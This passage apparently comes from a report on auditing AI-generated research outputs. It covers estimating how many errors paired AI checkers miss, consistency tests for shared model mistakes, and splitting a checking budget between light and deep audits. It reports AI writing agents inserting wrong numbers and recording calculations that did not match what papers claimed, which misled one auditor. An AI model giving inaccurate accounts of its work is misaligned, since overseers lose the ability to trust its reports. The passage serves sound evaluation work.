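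A checker that works differently may help more. Nguyen and Bagci drew a random sample of 300 numbers that AI agents had added to or changed in papers, and people who checked the doubtful ones found 16 errors. Two Claude models had already audited all 300 against the raw data. Both models flagged 10 of the 16 errors, they disagreed about four, and both passed the other two as correct. The two-checker formula would have given a total of at most 14.

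The researchers also had a program rerun the calculation that the writing agent had recorded for each number. The program caught 14 of the 16 errors, including the two that both models had passed. A separate audit by Claude Opus 5.5 caught 12. Together they caught all 16, so they had 10 in common, and the formula gives 14 × 12 ÷ 10 ≈ 17. That is much closer to the true count of 16, though the numbers are small and the researchers chose the audit's cutoff after seeing the results.

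An evaluator can find some of the mistakes two models share without knowing the truth. Gorbett and colleagues ask each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share a mistake. Counting these cases gives a minimum number of shared mistakes, but it misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. If two models both label a near-copy as original work, they would probably also reject the claim that it is a copy, so the test would miss their shared mistake.

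### Dividing a budget between light and deep checks

Deeply checking a random sample avoids much of this guesswork. The auditor spends far longer on each output than a normal evaluator could and uses better references, for example by searching several indexes or writing to source authors. Because the sample is random, the share of flawed outputs in it is a fair estimate of the share in the rest. Nguyen and Bagci's sample of 300 numbers came from 1,192 and contained 16 errors, so the estimate for the full set is roughly 64 errors.

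Suppose a team has 200 hours to check 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are flawed. A light check takes six minutes and catches 30% of flaws, while a deep check takes an hour and catches all of them. Neither raises false alarms, and repeating the light check finds nothing new because it uses the same references.

| How the team spends 200 hours | Flaws found | What it learns about the total |
| --- | --- | --- |
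| Light check of everything, twice | 30 | Only that there are at least 30 |
| Light check of everything, then deep check of 100 outputs that passed | about 37 | The light check missed about 68 (plausible range 28–135) |
| Deep check of 200 random outputs | about 20 | About 100 outputs are flawed (plausible range 62–150) |

The mixed plan finds the most flaws and shows that the light check misses more than it catches. Its estimate is rough, and halving its range would take about four times as many deep checks. Even if the 100 deep checks had found nothing, up to about 3% of the outputs that passed, or 29 outputs, could still be flawed.

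Here a light check takes a tenth as long as a deep one, so light checks find more flaws per hour than deep checks only if they catch more than a tenth of the flaws. From memory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 1.3% of Gupta and Pruthi's deliberate copies. A team relying on a check like that would find more copies by spending all its time on deep checks. A team with a good light check should first set aside time for enough deep checks to measure what the light check misses, then spend the rest of its time on light checks.

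The deep auditors should not see the light checker's reasoning or the AI system's own explanation. In an earlier audit by Nguyen and Bagci, the auditor could read the writing agent's recorded calculations. A second auditor without access to them disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors the first had reported. In about 10 of these, the first auditor had followed a recorded calculation that measured something slightly different from what the paper claimed.
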